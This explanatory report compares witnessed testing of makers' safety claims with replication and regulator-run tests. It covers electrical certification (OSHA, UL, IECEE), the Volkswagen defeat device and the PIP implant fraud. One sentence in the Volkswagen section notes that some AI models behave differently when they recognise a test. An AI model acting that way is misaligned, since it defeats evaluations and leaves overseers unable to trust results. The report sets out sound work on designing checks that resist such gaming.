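# Witness testing of manufacturers' safety claims by accredited third parties, compared with regulator-run test programmes

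## How a witnessed test works, and what the alternatives are

In witness testing, a manufacturer tests its safety claims about a product in its own laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, while someone from an outside organisation watches and then vouches for the result. Certifiers of electrical equipment have worked this way for decades. The two main alternatives are for the outside organisation to repeat the test in its own laboratory, or for a government body to run the test. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence, where the company that builds a model usually also runs the tests behind its safety claims.

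Electrical certification is useful for learning the vocabulary because the organisations involved have written nearly everything down. Before a maker can sell a small fan heater with a safety mark, somebody has to show that it meets a published standard, which might limit, among other things, how hot the casing and a nearby wall may get. The maker's engineers run the heater at full power, fix temperature sensors to it and compare the readings with the limits. This is an *acceptance test*, which a developer uses to decide that its product meets a stated requirement and is ready for release. The heater on the bench is the *test sample*, the specific unit, batch or version that was tested. It may be a hand-built prototype, but any later conclusions about the thousands of heaters coming off the production line start from that one unit.

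The maker is the *first party*, the buyer is the *second party*, and a *third party* is a body independent of both. An authority usually vets the third party as well, because an independent body is not necessarily competent. *Accreditation* is the authority's formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial for named tasks. A laboratory's accreditation for heaters, for example, does not cover medical equipment. California's 2026 laws address who may verify AI systems.

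A third party can check the heater maker's figures by sending an engineer to watch the maker run the test, which is called a *witnessed test*. It can also obtain a heater, repeat the test itself and compare the results, which is called *replication*. In a *regulator-run test*, a government body chooses the test, obtains the heaters and either does the testing or hires a laboratory to do it. Approval is usually based on tests done before the product goes on sale. *Surveillance* means checks after approval, on heaters coming out of the factory, on sale in shops or in use.

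### The American rules for testing laboratories

In the United States the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, requires independent testing and certification of much workplace equipment. It generally leaves this work to private organisations that it recognises as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs). OSHA explained in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) that when it designed the system in the 1980s, it meant to build on existing private laboratories and keep its own long-term role small. The best-known NRTL is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories and now trading as UL Solutions. Recognition is equivalent to accreditation and covers specific test standards at specific sites. An applicant must pass an on-site assessment to get it.

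OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), in force since October 2019, is based on two international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing laboratories, covering staff, equipment, calibration, methods and records. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products. A nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) has to satisfy both because it tests products and also decides whether to certify them.

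OSHA has changed how it interprets independence. Its regulation requires an NRTL to be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests, and of employers who have to use certified equipment. In 1995 OSHA took this to mean that an organisation financially independent of makers, sellers and users must do the analysis and make the decision, though it could still use the maker's own test data. Since 2019 OSHA has looked at whether the NRTL can identify, eliminate and control risks to its impartiality. This is arguably a softer test, because it depends on how the NRTL manages a conflict of interest. Under both interpretations, the maker still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

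ISO/IEC 17065 has a clause on each of the two problems this creates. The impartiality clause requires a certifier to keep looking for threats to its impartiality and bars it from designing or making the products it certifies. The confidentiality clause requires it to treat what it learns from a client as the client's property, unless the client has published it or agreed to its release, or the law compels disclosure. Laboratories have similar duties under ISO/IEC 17025. Someone buying a heater can therefore see its certification mark and directory entry, but normally not the test report.

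### A witnessed test at UL, step by step

UL Solutions' Data Acceptance Program (DAP) allows manufacturers to use their own facilities for the tests required for a UL mark. In one branch, the Witnessed Test Data Program, UL staff watch the tests.

UL assesses the laboratory before anyone tests a heater. OSHA requires every NRTL that witnesses tests at an outside laboratory to qualify that laboratory against the technical part of ISO/IEC 17025 and check it again at least once a year. The laboratory needs equipment and qualified staff equivalent to those UL would use for the same test. In a parallel programme for data from commercial laboratories, which UL set out in 2013, the laboratory's staff demonstrate each method in person, including how they place and fasten the thermocouples (the wire sensors that read temperature). A thermocouple that has come slightly loose from a heater's casing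 reads low, so a heater that is too hot could pass.

Most of the test method is already in the safety standard, but the certifier must next decide which clauses apply to this heater and in what order to run the tests. OSHA noted in 1995 that when an NRTL sends particular tests out to another organisation, the NRTL stipulates the tests and defines the procedures. IECEE, the international counterpart of the American system, works the same way for fully witnessed tests. It belongs to the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes most of the world's electrical standards. Under IECEE's handbook for testing at makers' sites, *Utilization of Customers' Testing Facilities* (2019), the certifier prepares the test programme and gives it to the maker's laboratory.

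The maker's technicians run the heater while the witness supervises the test. OSHA's 1995 conditions called for staff trained to take an active role in each phase of the test and instructed on the particular type of product. IECEE lists the duties in more detail: the witness checks the set-up, the instruments and their calibration, then monitors the test, watches the technicians take the readings, and confirms from objective evidence that the product meets the requirement. The witness should supervise the test as the certifier would in its own laboratory.

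The results then go to UL as a data package, under detailed rules meant to let a reviewer who was not present reconstruct what happened. UL's *Client Customer Support Guidance* (2025) recommends UL's own data sheets; a maker that uses its own must write them in English or attach a translation, state the units and keep the form under version control. UL's 2013 rules for commercial laboratories called for readings in ink, with errors lined out, initialled and explained, and no correction fluid. The sheets had to identify the sample for each test and give a reason for any test the laboratory skipped. For fully witnessed tests, the IECEE report form has separate lines for the tester and the witness. In a report by SGS Taiwan (2025), a testing laboratory, both lines are blank because SGS did the work on its own premises.

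UL makes the decision, after its reviewers check whether the laboratory tested the right sample by the right method with suitable equipment, and whether anything is missing. UL does not promise to accept data from commercial laboratories, and it reserves the right to check the data at any time, either by repeating the test itself or by sending a witness. In 1995 OSHA ruled out any arrangement in which the maker certifies its own product, so the NRTL must make the decision however much of the testing the maker does.

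### From watching every test to trusting the laboratory

Watching every test takes a lot of a certifier's time, and after many uneventful visits to the same laboratory, both sides start to question whether it is necessary. Certification schemes therefore let manufacturers earn less supervision. IECEE has formalised this as four stages for its CB scheme, under which certifiers in different countries accept each other's test reports unless they have documented technical reasons to refuse. The table follows IECEE's 2019 draft revision, but IECEE's *Rules operational documents guides* lists a later edition, in effect since September 2024. "Certifier" here includes the certifier's partner laboratory and its local representatives. The last column gives a ruling by Australian regulators.

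| Stage | Who runs the tests | What the certifier watches | Who picks the test sample | Who does the final technical review | Good for Australian certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certifier's staff, at the maker's site | Nothing to watch: its own people test | Certifier | Certifier (a second person) | Yes |
| 2 | Maker | Every test | Certifier | Certifier | Yes |
| 3 | Maker | Selected parts of every test programme | Certifier or maker | Certifier or maker | No |
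| 4 | Maker | Selected parts of selected test programmes | Maker | Maker (someone who did not run the test) | No |

A laboratory enters at Stage 1 or 2. To reach Stage 3, it must complete five full test programmes at Stage 2 or hold that stage for two years, and it must agree to join proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and the organisers look for outliers. Stage 4 requires another five complete programmes and an on-site assessment by a team from the wider scheme, which returns every three years. Even then, the certifier must return to watch tests when the laboratory takes on new kinds of test, new equipment or newly qualified staff, or when a product has new features, including software, that affect compliance. A laboratory that fails to keep up with these requirements drops to a lower stage or loses its place. If it produces an outlying result in a proficiency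 test, it must give IECEE the root cause and identify which past results the problem may have affected, even if it withdraws from the scheme.

The owner of one of these laboratories must have a substantial business interest in the product, liability for it and a reputation at stake, and IECEE bars independent laboratories from the role. The reasoning seems to be that a company held responsible for a product has its own reasons to test it properly. The certifier can enter the laboratory during working hours without an appointment, take samples for comparison, and repeat earlier tests before it issues a certificate. It may also watch by live video, but only after it has inspected the site in person, and not as its only means of supervision.

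UL grades its own programmes in a similar way, and its witnessed programme corresponds roughly to Stage 2. In the client data programme, one level up, UL Solutions accepts results from tests its staff did not see, after reassessing the laboratory every year and auditing all the data. Two further programmes, TCP and PPP, also let the maker's engineers do much of the engineering evaluation. In a 1995 notice, OSHA set conditions for relying on makers' tests in this way. The NRTL first had to witness the maker's tests and duplicate them in its own laboratory during a confidence-building period. After that, it had to visit every year, draw random samples and retest them. OSHA refused makers' own data for hazardous-location equipment, because many of those tests involve subjective analysis. It cancelled the notice in 2019. An NRTL may now accept witnessed data or makers' data under its ordinary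 management system unless its own procedures exclude it, and UL revised its data programmes to fit, as UL's *DAP Updates Implementation Guide* (2022) records.

IECEE gives certificates based on testing at a manufacturer's laboratory the same status as those based on testing at an independent one, at every stage, but Australia's electrical safety regulators distinguish between the stages. *IECEE CB test reports acceptance* (2023), guidance for the country's Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS), accepts Stage 1 and 2 reports for certification and refuses Stage 3 and 4 reports, because certification there requires accredited reports "independent from manufacturers own test results". A supplier of equipment in the scheme's two lower risk levels who does not need a certificate may still rely on a Stage 3 or 4 report, but may face regulatory action if the report turns out to be inadequate.

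The disagreement is about what the certifier is vouching for. At Stage 2, it can vouch for a particular test on a particular heater. At Stage 4, it mostly vouches for the laboratory and infers that the test was sound. Proficiency tests and outside assessments partly support that inference, but the maker's staff choose the heater, run the test, check the raw readings and sign the technical review, and for most products no outsider has seen any of this. The problem EESS describes is that certifiers were applying the rules inconsistently. The regulators do not cite unsafe products that were certified on Stage 3 or 4 reports. Their position is based on a principle about independence and does not depend on makers' laboratories having a poor record.

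Outsiders have little information with which to judge that record. IECEE publishes a register of the manufacturers' laboratories it has admitted and the standards they cover, but the assessment reports are confidential, and a manufacturer is not allowed to mention its status in advertising.

### Why makers want it, and what factory visits add

The main selling point of witnessed testing is speed. UL Solutions presents control over the timing of tests as the largest advantage for makers, and it names a failed test as the most common cause of delay. If the heater's wall gets too hot in the maker's own laboratory, the engineers who designed it are down the corridor, whereas the same failure at a certifier's laboratory in another city means a week of emails and a courier delivery. For other products, such as industrial furnaces, size and the cost of shipping matter more. In the 1980s OSHA already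 expected that "unique or special testing needs" would move some tests out of the certifier's building. Testing at home also keeps an unreleased product on the maker's premises, though UL does not mention secrecy among the benefits.

This convenience has a drawback for outsiders. A maker with its own test bench can test as many heaters as it likes before the witness arrives, then adjust the design or set aside the units that run hot. Adjusting the design is good engineering, but if the maker sets aside the hot units, the witness sees an accurate test of an unrepresentative heater. IECEE addresses part of this problem by requiring a sample representative of production, which the certifier selects at Stage 2, but if there is no production line yet, the certifier may have only two prototypes to choose from.

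Factory visits are meant to close that gap. OSHA requires the NRTL to begin surveillance of the factory, normally with a visit, before the first certified heater reaches a customer, and to keep visiting afterwards. The NRTL must visit at least four times a year if the products are for hazardous locations, or if it suspects a problem with production or the use of its mark. For other factories, two visits a year are enough if the maker can show that its quality controls work. Inspectors come unannounced, with exceptions for seasonal or long-interrupted production. They compare the heaters on the line with the documents that describe the certified design, confirm that the maker is using the accepted components, and check the calibration of the factory's test equipment. At least once every two years, they must physically inspect a representative sample of each product, though one model can represent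 similar ones.

Under UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), UL's field engineers get immediate access to any area where the maker builds or stores certified products. They pick units at random, audit the maker's test records and may watch the routine tests. For some products they also choose samples for retesting at a UL laboratory, which amounts to replication on production units. Unless UL directs otherwise, the maker packs and ships those samples itself, usually within five business days, so the company under examination has them between selection and retest. The record-keeping requirements are also looser than at certification. IECEE has makers' laboratories keep original test data for ten years, while UL's minimum for most factory records is six months. Where a factory tests every unit, the record for a batch can be a bare statement that the batch passed.

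### Five questions between a test result and a safe product

Even if the heater has passed and carries its mark, a buyer can conclude that it will not set fire to a living room only if five things are true. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

1. Does the test measure the hazard? (Do hot casings and hot walls have much to do with how heater fires start?)
2. Did the laboratory run the test as described? (Full power, sensors in place, long enough for temperatures to settle?)
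3. Was the tested item the one described? (Did the heater on the bench have the thermostat and the plastic listed in the file?)
4. Is the deployed item the same? (Do the heaters in the shops still have them?)
5. Does it behave the same outside the test? (In a dusty room, on an old extension lead, in its third winter?)

A witness is best placed to confirm that the laboratory ran the test as described. Someone who reads the data package later cannot know as well as the witness that the technicians waited for the temperature to level off. The witness can also open the tested heater and compare its parts with the drawings, but this reveals only visible differences, and plastic without its flame retardant looks much like plastic with it. The witness knows nothing about the heaters in the shops and may not depart from the standard to try a harsher test.

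Replication catches some errors that a witness would miss. If the maker's thermometer reads five degrees low but its calibration sticker is in date, a witness will record the wrong number in good faith, whereas a second laboratory will get a different one. When the two sets of readings agree, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of the maker's equipment. A repeat test on a heater supplied by the maker covers only that heater, but if the laboratory bought the heater in a shop, the test also gives evidence of whether the heaters on sale match the one originally tested, at least for that batch and for the properties measured. OSHA uses a cheaper check for the same purpose. An NRTL that accepts a report from the international scheme must physically inspect a representative sample of the product to confirm that it is the one in the report. Factory visits allow the comparison to be repeated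 over time, but only for products that have not yet left the factory.

Neither witnessing a test nor repeating it will reveal a hazard that the test leaves out. If most heater fires start when a curtain falls across the grille, but the standard doesn't include a curtain, a heater could pass the test a hundred times and still be a fire risk. Somebody has to collect information on how fires start in the places where people use heaters, and then change the test. A regulator that runs its own programme has more freedom to vary the test than a certifier working to a published standard. It can buy ten heaters without telling the maker and drape curtains over them, but it can test only for hazards it has thought of or heard about.

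How a product behaves outside the test is the hardest thing for any laboratory to check. The evidence comes from fire investigators' reports, burnt units that customers return, and measurements on heaters after some years of ordinary use. The American system gathers little of this evidence. OSHA requires NRTLs to inspect certified products in the field, but it defines the purpose of those inspections as ensuring that the certification mark is used properly. NRTLs must also tell OSHA immediately about any hazard that leads them to suspend or withdraw a certification, and about safety recalls they know of, but by then the problem has usually already occurred.

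Dust and old wiring make a product behave differently by accident, but a maker can also cause the difference deliberately with a *defeat device*, a design feature that makes a product perform better under test conditions than in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected the official emissions test. A heater could similarly have a controller that cuts the power whenever it detects the long, steady, unobstructed run typical of a test bench. The witness would then correctly report a pass, and a second laboratory that followed the same procedure would get the same temperatures.

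## Volkswagen's diesel cars: software that recognised the official test

Volkswagen's software let its diesel cars pass official emissions tests under two different systems. In the United States, the company tested its own cars with no outsider present, and a government laboratory repeated some of the tests. In Europe, an outside testing body ran the test or watched it. The evidence against Volkswagen came from university engineers who drove the cars on ordinary roads.

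The pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when fuel burns in air. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, harms human health and makes up a much larger share of the NOx from diesel engines than from petrol engines.

### How the two systems approved a car

A carmaker selling in the United States runs the official emissions test itself and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal air pollution regulator. EPA can then repeat the test in its own laboratory, which is called *confirmatory testing*. It repeats about 15% of tests, choosing some at random and others because it sees a particular risk, according to the European Court of Auditors' review *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

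Europe uses *type approval*, in which a national authority certifies a prototype and the maker may then sell that model across the EU. The authority accredits *technical services* to do the testing. A technical service may test in its own laboratory or the maker's. If it only watches the test at the maker's laboratory, this is a witnessed test much like UL's.

A European Parliament inquiry after the scandal found that carmakers were free to choose their technical service and that most testing took place in the makers' own laboratories, according to a summary by the European Court of Auditors. Makers could test a new model many times before inviting the technical service to the final run. The inquiry also found that fees from makers were a significant source of income for the authorities and the technical services, which carried out only the minimum checks that the law required. Transport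 & Environment, a campaign group, reviewed the evidence that the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities gave to the inquiry. It concluded that none of them had checked cars outside the approval test or enforced the EU's ban on defeat devices, law since 2007.

These are serious weaknesses, but a stricter witness would not have caught Volkswagen.

### How a car can recognise a laboratory

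In the official test, the car stands on a set of rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while a driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The American city cycle lasts 31 minutes, covers 11 miles and never exceeds 57 miles an hour. The European cycle of the time lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. Regulators publish these cycles in full so that any laboratory can reproduce them, so a programmer can also write them into a car's software.

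A car can also detect the rollers from its steering, which stays straight while the wheels spin. On a real road, nobody drives 11 miles in city traffic without turning the steering wheel. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quoted EPA's formal accusation, which listed the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car has legitimate uses for all these readings, but together they were enough to separate the test from nearly all normal driving.

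When the readings matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on, and at other times it reduced them. Volkswagen told regulators that the cars had a second set of engine-control settings for use only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

As with the heater whose controller recognises the test bench, a witness would have seen a genuine pass, because the exhaust was clean for those 31 minutes. Opening the bonnet would not have revealed the problem, because the catalyst and sensors were all where the drawings showed them. A second laboratory that copied the original conditions more closely would only have made the software more likely to recognise the test. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, but the car is easier to understand because its official test is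 so rigid.

### What the cars did on the road

The project that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team that did the work. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had already found that diesel cars on particular European routes emitted NOx at four to seven times the legal limits on average. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were tighter. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), West Virginia University proposed options costing up to about $194,000, and the ICCT hired it for about $69,000.

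*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) covered three vehicles, labelled A, B and C. Vehicles A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine but different NOx controls. Vehicle A stored NOx in a trap, which the engine had to clean out regularly with fuel-rich exhaust. Vehicle B sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust, where a catalyst used it to break down the NOx. Vehicle C also used urea, but was a much heavier four-wheel-drive with a 3.0-litre engine. The researchers rented A and C from rental agencies and got B from a private owner, so no manufacturer helped choose the cars. They scanned all three for fault codes and found none. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters, A and B, as Volkswagens.

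Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which consisted of gas analysers and a flow meter connected to the exhaust pipe. To check the equipment, the team took Vehicle B to the laboratory where the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, tests cars for certification. Over the official city cycle, CARB's instruments measured 0.018 grams of NOx per kilometre, and the portable system measured slightly less, at 0.015.

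The team then drove five fixed routes in California, most of them twice and with different drivers. The table shows NOx as a multiple of the federal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, calculated from Thompson and colleagues' published averages.

| Test | Distance | Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official city cycle, CARB laboratory | 18 km | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
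| Los Angeles highway | 70 km | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 26 km | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Foothills, with a climb of about 1,000 m | 59 km | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| Downtown San Diego | 21 km | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| Downtown San Francisco | 27 km | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The laboratory result matters as much as the road results. CARB, a regulator, had tested cars from a rental agency and a private owner in its own certification laboratory, and both had passed by a wide margin. Judged by the five questions about the heater, CARB had run the test as described, on the right cars, and they were the same cars that customers were driving. The answer was unsatisfactory only for the last question, whether the product behaves the same outside the test.

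The gentleness of the official cycle was part of the problem with many diesels, but it does not explain these cars' emissions. The downtown Los Angeles route follows, with small changes, the streets that engineers originally used to develop the American city cycle, and the Volkswagens emitted 23 and 19 times the NOx limit there. CARB also ran both cars through a faster laboratory cycle whose average speed, 78 kilometres an hour, was almost identical to that of the highway route. Vehicle B's NOx was about 97% below the limit in that laboratory test but eight times the limit on the highway.

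Other innocent explanations are too small to account for the excess NOx. The instruments and the two people on board made the Volkswagens about 10% heavier than the weight used for laboratory tests. All the road tests started with a warm engine, which should have reduced NOx. Vehicle A's NOx rose by 19% to 97% on three routes when it was burning soot out of its particle filter, but one of those drives was also in rush-hour traffic. Hills had an effect, since even Vehicle C reached ten times the limit in the foothills, but on the other routes it stayed close to the limit with the same urea technology as Vehicle B.

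The team also drove Vehicle B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, although they sometimes met it on flat stretches under cruise control. The car could therefore also have passed a short road test at a steady speed on flat road.

Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and confined their conclusions to those three. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. For Vehicle B, they suggested that the catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be injecting less urea so that the owner could go longer between refills. They could not tell from the exhaust alone whether a design was poor or dishonest.

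### From a puzzling result to an admission

The university delivered its report on 15 May 2014. Volkswagen gave notice of a voluntary recall in December, but the regulators were not satisfied and demanded an explanation of the emissions. According to Thiruvengadam's timeline, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB on 3 September 2015 that the cars used a defeat device. EPA issued its notice of violation, the formal accusation, on 18 September, sixteen months after the report.

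The California Air Resources Board announced in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that the notice covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. It applied to roughly 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon said that 11 million were affected worldwide. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving.

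The road study showed a gap between emissions on the road and in the official test, but the cause was established only when Volkswagen admitted it. The university could publish its numbers and the ICCT could publicise them, but neither could make Volkswagen explain the gap. EPA and CARB could, because a carmaker needs their approval to sell cars.

Europe had evidence of a gap between laboratory and road emissions sooner, but did less with it. The Joint Research Centre had reported the gap in 2011. After the scandal, authorities in eight European countries retested diesel cars, and almost all the recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, some by more than ten times. With results this poor across the market, a car with a defeat device did not stand out. The European Court of Auditors treats defeat devices as one reason among several for the gap. Another is that makers can prepare cars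 carefully for a fixed test. Some had exploited loopholes in the old European cycle by adjusting the brakes, choosing favourable tyre pressures or disabling equipment such as the alternator.

The penalties also differed between the United States and the EU. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty, and had to repair or withdraw most of the cars. By early 2019 no EU member state had fined a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules, though some had used consumer or commercial law. The Dutch consumer authority imposed the highest fine available to it, €450,000. Volkswagen recalled more than eight million cars in the EU, mostly for new software. The few public test results suggested that the recall had a modest effect. When motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars at motorway speeds, NOx emissions had fallen by 25% on average.

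### The case for tests that makers cannot predict

Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that, within days of the notice, EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding evaluations to its confirmatory testing to look for defeat devices. The extra tests work only if carmakers cannot predict them, because software like Volkswagen's looks for a pattern its programmers already know. If a laboratory runs the official cycle, then repeats it with the phases in a different order or with somebody turning the steering wheel, the pattern no longer matches and the car returns to its road settings. A large difference between the two runs then needs explaining.

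More testing would probably have achieved little if the tests had remained predictable. The EPA tested an average of 40 models a year between 2009 and 2013, and Volkswagen sold cars with defeat devices throughout that period.

There are still good reasons to keep a fixed test. A legal limit has to mean the same thing for every maker, and road measurements vary a great deal. On the Los Angeles highway, Vehicle A emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on one drive and 0.81 on another. The second drive was in the evening rush hour, at a little over half the average speed, and the car was cleaning its particle filter. Both figures are valid, but a maker fined on the basis of the second could fairly ask whether its competitors had been tested in easier conditions. Regulators can use the fixed test to decide whether a car meets the limit, and an unpredictable test to check whether the fixed one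 can be trusted. That check doesn't need much precision when the gap is fifteenfold. Cheap roadside sensors that measure passing exhaust are often accurate enough to pick out cars that deserve a proper test.

Europe went further and made a road test part of approval. The Commission had started work on the test in 2011, before the scandal, which sped up the legislation. The car carries portable measuring equipment through urban, rural and motorway traffic, and its average NOx emissions must stay under the limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part. Diesel cars must emit no more than 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory, but the first road limit was 168, after the Commission had proposed 128. For all new cars registered from January 2021, the road limit fell to 114.4, which is 43% above the laboratory limit to allow for the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

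By November 2018, 463 diesel types on the German market had met the 168-milligram limit. Diesels built to the Euro 5 standard had averaged about 800 milligrams on the road, and those built to the first version of Euro 6 had averaged about 450. The comparison slightly favours the newer cars, because it sets passes in a defined road test against averages from wider driving. But manufacturers had to fit better emission controls to pass, so this is the best evidence that the reforms reduced pollution.

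The road test still has published limits, such as excluding temperatures below minus 7°C and aggressive driving. Traffic and routes vary too much for software to identify the test from a stored speed trace, but it can use an ordinary temperature sensor to detect when the air is too cold for a valid test. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might optimise cars for conditions within the limits and leave emissions high outside them, and it saw testing beyond the limits as a possible solution. The Commission has also developed a method for finding defeat devices that includes modified road tests and surprise testing.

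Since May 2016, manufacturers seeking European approval have also had to declare the normal emissions strategy in a car's software and any auxiliary strategy that replaces it in particular conditions. Some auxiliary strategies have a legitimate purpose, but failing to declare one is itself a breach.

### Europe's new checks, and how many there are

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since September 2020, rebuilt the approval system but kept witnessed testing. It sorts technical services into four categories by the work they may do:

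- Category A services run tests in their own facilities.
- Category B services supervise tests at the premises of the manufacturer or a third party, including the preparation.
- Category C services regularly assess how the manufacturer keeps production in line with the approved design.
- Category D services supervise or carry out tests and inspections of that production.

A manufacturer's in-house laboratory can also become a technical service if it is accredited. Someone who only watched tests at Volkswagen's premises before 2015 could do much the same job today, under closer supervision.

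The larger changes concern cars already on the market. Under the regulation as consolidated in July 2024 (European Union, 2024), each country must keep its market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, separate from its approval authority, though both can sit in the same organisation. The surveillance authority can demand access to a car's software and algorithms. Each year it must also carry out at least one vehicle test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country the year before, with a minimum of five tests.

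The Netherlands registered 455,158 new light vehicles in 2016. At one test per 40,000 vehicles, the European Court of Auditors counted 11 required tests a year. At least a fifth of them must deal with emissions, so the Dutch authority has to test three vehicles a year for emissions (rounded up), or about one for every 150,000 new vehicles. The other eight tests can deal with any of the dozens of other requirements that a new model must meet.

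Even three tests a year can be useful, because a defeat device is in the software of every car of the same model, so testing one car can expose all of them. But at that rate, the authority would need more than 150 years to test the 463 diesel types on that German list. It therefore has to choose models carefully, and the regulation requires it to consider risk, complaints and results from recognised outside testers. Countries can also share the work.

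The one-fifth rule applies only to authorities that carry out more than five tests a year, so a country with fewer than 200,000 new registrations can meet its quota with five tests, none of them on emissions. The regulation also describes the required emissions tests as comparable to approval tests. An authority can therefore fill its quota using only tests that a maker would expect.

The Commission's own tests make up for some of this. It can choose production cars, which the maker must supply for fair compensation, or test registered cars with the owner's agreement. It cannot hire the technical service that did the original approval test. Makers must hand over every setting needed to reproduce that test, so the Commission can repeat the official result before looking for conditions in which it no longer holds. The Joint Research Centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, more than EPA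 had averaged before the scandal. The Commission can also fine makers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, if no member state has already fined them.

### The programmes in 2026

There is less evidence on how well the new checks work than on what the law requires. The European Court of Auditors made its 2019 paper a review rather than an audit because the main changes were too recent to have measurable effects. The Court noted that several countries had once tested cars on the market, but all except Sweden had stopped. Enforcement has remained uneven since then. Approval authorities in at least two member states did not carry out the checks on manufacturers that EU rules required for the carbon dioxide figures on new cars' certificates.

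Member states had to report to the Commission by 1 September 2025 on how they were applying the approval and surveillance procedures. Teffer, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, had to request those reports under the EU's access-to-documents rules. The EPA, by contrast, publishes data from its car tests. The Commission is still extending the European regulation. Its *Gedelegeerde Verordening (EU) …/... van de Commissie* (2026), adopted on 13 July, amends the regulation's environmental provisions and refers to new rules on brake particles, which exhaust tests do not measure.

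In July 2026, the US EPA proposed easing its rules for heavy trucks by reducing warranty requirements, delaying longer durability requirements and letting makers keep selling current engines while they finish new ones (Reuters, *US EPA proposes easing Biden heavy-truck emissions rules*, 2026). These changes concern requirements and deadlines for truck makers, not how EPA checks cars. The extra evaluations EPA announced in 2015 are harder for outsiders to assess than an ordinary test programme, because publishing the details needed to judge them would also help carmakers prepare for them.

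## PIP breast implants: a product changed after approval

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that contained a different silicone gel from the one in its approved design. This was a simpler way to cheat than Volkswagen's, in which the cars that passed the official test were the same ones that customers drove. Laboratory tests on PIP implants from a clinic could have exposed the switch, but the company that certified PIP never ordered any.

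### How Europe approves a medical device

Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many products by writing general safety requirements into law and leaving the technical details to European standards bodies. A maker puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the requirements. For low-risk products the maker can do this alone, but for riskier ones it needs a *notified body*, a certifier that a member state has judged competent and notified to the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private companies (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*).

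The maker chooses the notified body and hires it under a private contract, much as an American heater maker hires UL. (Researchers in Gujarat, India, later tested what happens when firms stop choosing and paying their auditors.) But UL's approval starts from tests on a particular heater. Under the directive that governed PIP's implants, the notified body audited the maker's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting the product. It also examined the design file and returned periodically to check that the maker was following those procedures. It could ask for product tests, but the directive did not generally require it to.

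PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a certification company in Cologne. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, they also needed a design certificate, which TÜV issued on 15 March 2004.

### The gel and the audits

PIP's design file named a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. Criminal investigators established that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The substitute was a much cheaper industrial silicone. PIP therefore changed the product after TÜV had approved its quality system but before TÜV certified the design in 2004, so the certificate described an implant that the factory had already begun to replace.

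TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, whereas UL's factory inspectors normally come unannounced. In court, TÜV said an audit normally involves reviewing documents, questioning employees and following randomly chosen batches through the factory's records. TÜV did not have the implants themselves examined.

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. The notice gave them time to make the factory match its paperwork, so even a more attentive auditor might have seen nothing wrong on the factory floor.

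PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. The French courts found instead that PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil. On the courts' account, anyone who compared the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made could have seen the problem.

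Testing implants would have been more direct, but testing only one might not have exposed the fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that PIP filled some implants with medical gel and others with industrial gel, apparently at random. If half the implants in a batch contained industrial gel, testing one randomly chosen implant would miss the fraud half the time, while testing five would miss it about 3% of the time.

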